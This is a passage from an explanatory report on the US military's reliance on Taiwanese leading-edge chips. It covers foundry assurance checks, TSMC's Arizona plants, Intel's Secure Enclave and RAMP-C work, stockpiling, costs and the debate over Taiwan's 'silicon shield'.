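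Slow approvals make it difficult for DoD to use the newest chips. The National Academies estimate that a chip factory stays state of the art for only three to five years. The GPS program spent more than two years getting access to the technology it needed, which would use up at least 40% of a factory's time at the state of the art. Weapons development can take fifteen years or more. Even with instant access to the newest chips, DoD would gain little if programs chose their parts early and then kept them for a decade.

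### Objections to relying on checks

Foundries may refuse to share their records, many of which are trade secrets. In RAMP, licenses restricted some data to named individuals, and some design-software companies required nondisclosure agreements before anyone could see their tools' output. Coleman's panel doubted that such arrangements would work on a larger scale. TSMC might be harder to persuade than the foundries in the trial, since DoD would be a tiny customer with unusual demands. The National Academies found that leading chip companies do not seek DoD's business and sometimes avoid it.

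Secret designs are a harder problem. Designers can add the sensitive part later, as the GPS developers planned to do, but only if they can separate it from the rest of the circuit. Otherwise, an accredited factory still has to make the chip.

DoD's demand that MQA match the Trusted Foundry program is reasonable for protecting secrets. It is harder to defend for preventing tampering, because the Trusted Foundry program has no measured level of protection against tampering for MQA to match.

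Some experts think DoD should put its effort elsewhere. The National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024) summarizes a 2024 workshop where Mike Lyden of Draper Laboratory argued that cyberattacks meant to disrupt operations were a more likely threat than sophisticated hidden circuits. Wayne Austad of Idaho National Laboratory preferred to build systems that can cope with untrusted parts, since securing every part is impractical. Saverio Fazzari of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton wanted the government to own and operate a leading-edge factory, though DoD's small orders would make it very hard to afford.

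### MQA in 2025 and 2026

MQA started slowly. DoD missed a January 2021 deadline for the security standards it needed, and that April NSA declined to co-lead the effort because it could not expand its work in time, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). Rink reported that in August 2022 DoD still described MQA as a proposed method that nobody had "verified or validated". NDIA's *Clear Demand Signal Needed for CHIPS Success* (2024) found that there were still no standards with different tiers of assurance.

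DoD's June 2025 instruction on access to trusted chips keeps the idea of MQA but not the name. It uses the term "evidence-based assurance", defined as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence. This fits the panel's view that assurance is a matter of judgment, and the panel's review informed the draft, according to a DoD presentation published by NDIA (2023). The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features and the use of an accredited supplier, so the instruction treats vetting and checking as compatible.

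On August 25, 2026, NSA published its first guide to checking custom chips, along with a catalog of threats in 18 categories, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. The guide covers only the lowest of the three levels, and NSA plans two more. For FPGAs, which account for much of the military's known dependence on Taiwan, NSA had published guides to all three levels by May 2024.

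The new guide still restricts programs' use of commercial foundries. It keeps the rule on accredited suppliers and adds checks for any work done elsewhere, according to Rambus, which sells chip security technology. The guide mostly leaves out confidentiality and packages that combine several chips, though many of the most advanced processors now come in such packages.

### A sound chip can still be stuck in Taiwan

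Checking chips does not secure their supply. Coleman's panel says that MQA protects "availability", by which the panel means that a chip DoD already has will work when needed. It uses a separate word, "access", for being able to get chips at all. During a blockade, DoD could be unable to collect a batch of TSMC chips even if its records for them were flawless.

Better checks could even increase the dependence. If DoD became comfortable approving custom chips from Taiwan, more weapons would contain them. The panel hoped standard checks would instead reduce the dependence by letting DoD buy from several suppliers in different countries. But contractors would have to adapt each design to a second foundry and check the new version before a crisis, and few foundries other than TSMC offer the newest nodes.

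## The case for leading-edge chip production in the United States

The third response is to make leading-edge chips in the United States. Accredited US factories make nothing newer than 12 nm, and checking chips made in Taiwan would not help if a blockade stopped their delivery. Supporters argue that future forces will need leading-edge chips, that nearly all of them have come from Taiwan, that this supply could stop, and that only plants on US soil would keep delivering if it did.

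### Who makes the argument

The claim about future forces mostly concerns AI. CSIS noted in 2022 that Senator Mike Rounds had called defending against AI-equipped enemies without using AI "an invitation to disaster." The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, warned that an adversary could gain "the upper hand in every domain of warfare" by overtaking the United States in chips or cutting off its access to the newest ones.

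In 2021 the NSCAI's chair and vice chair, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, wrote that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. In 2022 the United States had 0% of the world's factory capacity below 10 nm, according to an industry estimate that the National Academies cite.

CSIS sees almost no chance that TSMC or Taiwan's government would willingly withhold chips from the United States. It worries instead about Chinese military action, Chinese pressure on TSMC, and natural disasters such as earthquakes and droughts.

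In June 2020, senators introduced two bills to support chip plants in the United States. The CHIPS for America Act, from John Cornyn and Mark Warner, offered subsidies for chip factories. The American Foundries Act, from Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, included $5 billion for DoD to support plants making secure chips for defense and intelligence.

The claim that only US plants would survive a cutoff is the weakest of the four, because a blockade of Taiwan would not close factories in Japan or Europe. The National Academies prefer to spread the risk among allies. They expect that sourcing everything at home would be prohibitively expensive and would probably cause the country to lose its technological lead. They still want at least one high-volume, leading-edge commercial foundry in the United States for the next 10 to 20 years.

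### The 2006 forecast

In 2006 the Defense Science Board, which advises DoD, and a British counterpart predicted that US factories would be able to meet DoD's needs for the next 10 to 20 years if something disrupted supply from East Asia. The board argued that companies had no strong reason to move production abroad, because most of the cost of making a wafer comes from the plant and its machines, and cheap labor therefore saves little.

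The National Academies say the board failed to foresee large foreign subsidies for building plants. The board was right that buildings and machines account for most of the cost of making chips, but this meant a government could make production much cheaper by helping to pay for them. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 16% in 2007 to 10% in 2022.

Subsidies are probably only part of the explanation. The National Academies attribute the subsidy argument to the US chip industry, which wants subsidies itself. American companies also fell behind technically or gave up. Intel's delays and manufacturing setbacks let TSMC pull ahead (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*), and GlobalFoundries abandoned 7 nm.

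The board's 20-year period ends in 2026, and leading-edge chips are again being made in the United States. But for several of those years, DoD would have had no domestic source of the newest chips if supply from Taiwan had stopped.

### Pressure on TSMC and the Arizona plants

In 2019 and early 2020, US officials pressed TSMC to make military chips in the United States. CSIS describes the military's reliance on Taiwan as an important reason for the pressure, though officials did not know how much the military relied on it. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in October 2019 that a US plant would depend on closing the cost gap with Taiwan.

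In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona to make 5 nm chips. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the chips would power everything from AI to F-35s. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, with $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, a 25% tax credit for building and equipping them, and $2 billion for DoD's own chip programs. TSMC won up to $6.6 billion in grants. It has since expanded its plans to ten plants and about $250 billion, according to a New York Times article cited in Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026).

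CSIS predicted in 2022 that by the time TSMC's first Arizona plant opened, the state of the art would have moved to 3 nm and stayed in Taiwan. This was about right, since the plant began volume production at the end of 2024 using a 4 nm process, an improved version of 5 nm, when TSMC was already making 3 nm chips in Taiwan. TSMC has planned to start 3 nm production at a second Arizona plant in 2027, so in late 2026 its newest process in Arizona still appears to be 4 nm, while in Taiwan it has moved on to 2 nm.

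TSMC's Arizona plant has real production capacity, but the company's commercial customers decide what it makes. It is not public whether any of the plant's chips go into military systems. They could easily end up there without DoD knowing, because DoD rarely traces off-the-shelf chips back to the factory that made them.

### Secure Enclave and the stake in Intel

In September 2024, Intel announced that the government had also awarded it up to $3 billion under the CHIPS Act for Secure Enclave, a program to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips for government use (Intel 2024). The full $3 billion would equal more than 11 years of DoD's direct microcircuit purchases.

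In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave that the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations.

The government's shares in Intel do not entitle DoD to any chips, and the government took no seat on Intel's board. It has the right to buy another 5% of the company at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. This may discourage Intel from selling the business, but it does not oblige Intel to keep developing new processes.

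The Senate Armed Services Committee wants limits on DoD's investments in companies, an oversight board and regular briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The limits may not affect the Intel deal, because the Commerce Department made it.

### Test chips and the first outside customer

DoD tested 18A, Intel's newest process, through Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C), a follow-on to the program that tried out MQA. 18A is roughly comparable to TSMC's 2 nm process. RAMP-C began in 2021, before 18A was ready. Intel first developed the technology and the tools designers would need, then brought in customers, then made and tested prototypes.

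Nvidia, Qualcomm, IBM and Microsoft took part in RAMP-C early on, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023. The program paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process, according to *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (James, 2026). Two smaller defense suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in January 2025, according to *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* (Smith, 2026).

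Intel announced the program's completion on July 28, 2026. It said the prototypes showed readiness for secure manufacturing at scale, and that customers could now move to Secure Enclave for volume production. The prototypes are good evidence that defense contractors can design for 18A, but weaker evidence that Intel can reliably deliver finished military chips for years. In the announcement, Intel did not name any weapon that would use the chips or give delivery dates.

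Intel has a factory making its own chips on its 18A process. The first was a laptop processor called Panther Lake, produced in Arizona, according to CTech's *We are building a new Intel*. But a foundry also needs outside customers, and Intel struggled to find them. On November 18, 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A.

Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the order. The customer will use 18A-P, an enhanced version of 18A that Intel (2026) said in June had entered risk production, the early manufacturing done before a process is fully proven. Intel has so far only promised to make these chips, and the promise is to a customer other than DoD, but commercial orders would help pay for the factories DoD hopes to use.

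Rojas reports that Tan also put 18A's yield, the share of chips that work, at 70%, but that Tan did not say how Intel measured it. Yield depends heavily on chip size. If random defects cause the failures and 70% of small chips work, only about 24% of chips four times as large would work (0.7 to the fourth power). Designers can build in spare circuits to save some of the faulty chips, but a good yield for a laptop chip does not guarantee a good yield for a large AI processor.

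### Chip sourcing in the 2027 defense bills

Congress has not yet agreed on a final defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

The House bill would bar DoD from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips, which are useful in power electronics. The ban would cover only non-commercial chips, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill would also let DoD use its Defense Industrial Base Fund for advanced packaging, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

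In June the committee also adopted an item on older chips, noting that munitions, radars and aircraft use them for decades after commercial markets move on. Its *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #1* (2026) lists another item, on trusted supply chains for microelectronics. The Senate committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a study of what electronics DoD needs. The study could be useful because DoD still cannot say which of its weapons depend on which factories.

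These measures mostly address Chinese suppliers, older parts and packaging. Banning Chinese chips does little to reduce the risk from a blockade of Taiwan, and could increase dependence on Taiwan if contractors replaced Chinese parts with Taiwanese ones.

### Is a factory in Arizona enough?

TSMC's Arizona plant does not make the chips that many current weapons need. It runs a 4 nm process, while most FPGAs on the market use nodes between 16 and 28 nm, so it cannot simply start making an F-35 FPGA if shipments from Taiwan stop. TSMC designed its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, for nodes from 12 to 28 nm, which is much closer to what these weapons need. A factory in an allied country might therefore be a better backup for the F-35 than one in Arizona, provided the chip's designer qualified the part there before a crisis.

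The Arizona plant is better suited to military AI and supercomputing. The processors in the El Capitan supercomputer are made with TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes, and future processors could use the newer processes planned for Arizona. But AI processors also need advanced packaging to connect them to memory, and Nvidia's first Arizona-made AI chips had to go to Taiwan for this step. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, a blockade of Taiwan could leave DoD with finished wafers it could not use.

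Intel has an advantage here because it does advanced packaging in New Mexico. It has also worked with DoD on packaging through the SHIP program, which Secure Enclave builds on. Rojas reports that in November 2026 Microsoft became the first company to announce that it would use one of Intel's packaging methods for its own data center chips.

Even a US plant with packaging nearby would need foreign machines, materials and expertise. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. If Taiwan were cut off, an Arizona plant could probably keep running for a while, but solving production problems or moving to a new node would be much harder without TSMC's engineers in Taiwan.

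### Relying on TSMC or on Intel

TSMC has the stronger record in manufacturing. It makes huge numbers of advanced chips for many customers and does not need DoD's business to keep its factories full. The National Academies recommend encouraging both TSMC and Samsung, which is building a plant in Texas, to make advanced chips in the United States, but expect both companies to keep most of their production in their home countries.

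Foreign ownership makes classified work difficult, since a foreign-owned company normally needs special arrangements to keep secrets from its owners. An invasion of Taiwan would be a harder problem, because if China controlled TSMC's headquarters, the US government might have to separate the Arizona business from its parent company, and the plant might lose the support it needs to advance.

Intel avoids much of this problem. It describes itself as the only US company that researches, develops and manufactures leading-edge chips, and it already works with DoD on secure production. But its foundry business is still small, and American chipmakers' business decisions have let DoD down before. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might pause or cancel 14A, the generation after 18A, if it could not find a major outside customer.

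The National Academies say that favoring one company as a government's sole supplier, or "national champion", has a highly problematic record. They prefer competition among several foundries, with at least some leading-edge production in the United States, and think this is worth some extra cost. It makes sense for DoD to use Intel for designs that need tighter security and TSMC or Samsung for ordinary advanced chips. But a chip designed for one company's process cannot automatically be made on another's, so having two foundries in the country does not give each weapon two chip suppliers.

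### Cost, small orders and stockpiles

Making chips in the United States costs 20% to 30% more than abroad, mainly because other governments subsidize their industries, according to the National Academies. The Academies expect US support to be necessary well beyond the CHIPS Act's five years. As Congress wrote it in 2022, the Act's tax credit covers only plants whose construction begins before the end of 2026.

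DoD's own demand cannot justify such spending. According to CSIS, an American chipmaker once complained that the military wanted chips in "twos and threes" while commercial producers wanted unlimited orders. The National Academies say DoD should use factories that make most of their money from commercial customers. DoD would then pay for only a small share of the chips, and the wider subsidies would also protect phone makers, cloud companies and the rest of the economy.

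DoD's small orders could be an advantage in a crisis. Apple and Nvidia would want far more chips than US plants could make, but most weapons programs would need only a few wafers. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act of 1950 partly to let the government put military orders first. If a large plant could make the right chips, a few days of its production could help DoD a great deal while taking little supply from other customers.

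Stockpiling chips looks cheaper for weapons already in production. The roughly $3 billion for Secure Enclave would have paid for about 28 orders the size of Lockheed's 2013 purchase of F-35 FPGAs. DoD could also pay designers to adapt important FPGAs to a second foundry while supply is still normal, and neither approach requires the newest factories.

A stockpile only helps if DoD knows which parts it will need and how long a disruption might last. DoD often lacks this information, and a long war would use up missiles faster than peacetime planners expect. Stockpiling also works poorly for AI data centers, because their processors become outdated within a few years. The case for US plants is therefore strongest for AI chips and for weapons not yet designed, while stockpiles and redesign are probably better value for many weapons DoD already has.

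### Could US plants make Taiwan less safe?

Some people in Taiwan worry that moving chip production to the United States would weaken the island's "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips. When TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would invest a further $100 billion in the United States, former president Ma Ying-jeou accused Taiwan's government of selling the company to the United States.

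Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made nearly the opposite argument that September. He wanted the United States to make half the chips it needs, and said this would leave it better able to defend Taiwan. A military that runs short of chips early in a war would be a less useful ally, but Lutnick's argument does not show that the United States would still want to defend Taiwan once it made more of its own chips.

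Lyle Goldstein worries that chips could draw the United States into a war. In November 2026 he argued that TSMC's investment could give the country a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He thinks the investment may come to look like a bribe meant to strengthen the silicon shield. He welcomes the US factories and accepts that in theory they make the country less dependent on foreign supply in a crisis, but he does not think protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan can justify fighting China, a nuclear power.

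Which worry is more realistic depends partly on how independent the Arizona plants become. If they cannot run for long without engineers and packaging in Taiwan, the United States will still have a strong economic reason to protect the island, as Goldstein fears. That reason will weaken, as people in Taiwan fear, if the plants can operate alone. Chips are only one factor in the decision to defend Taiwan. The United States supported Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and a war to protect the factories could easily destroy them.
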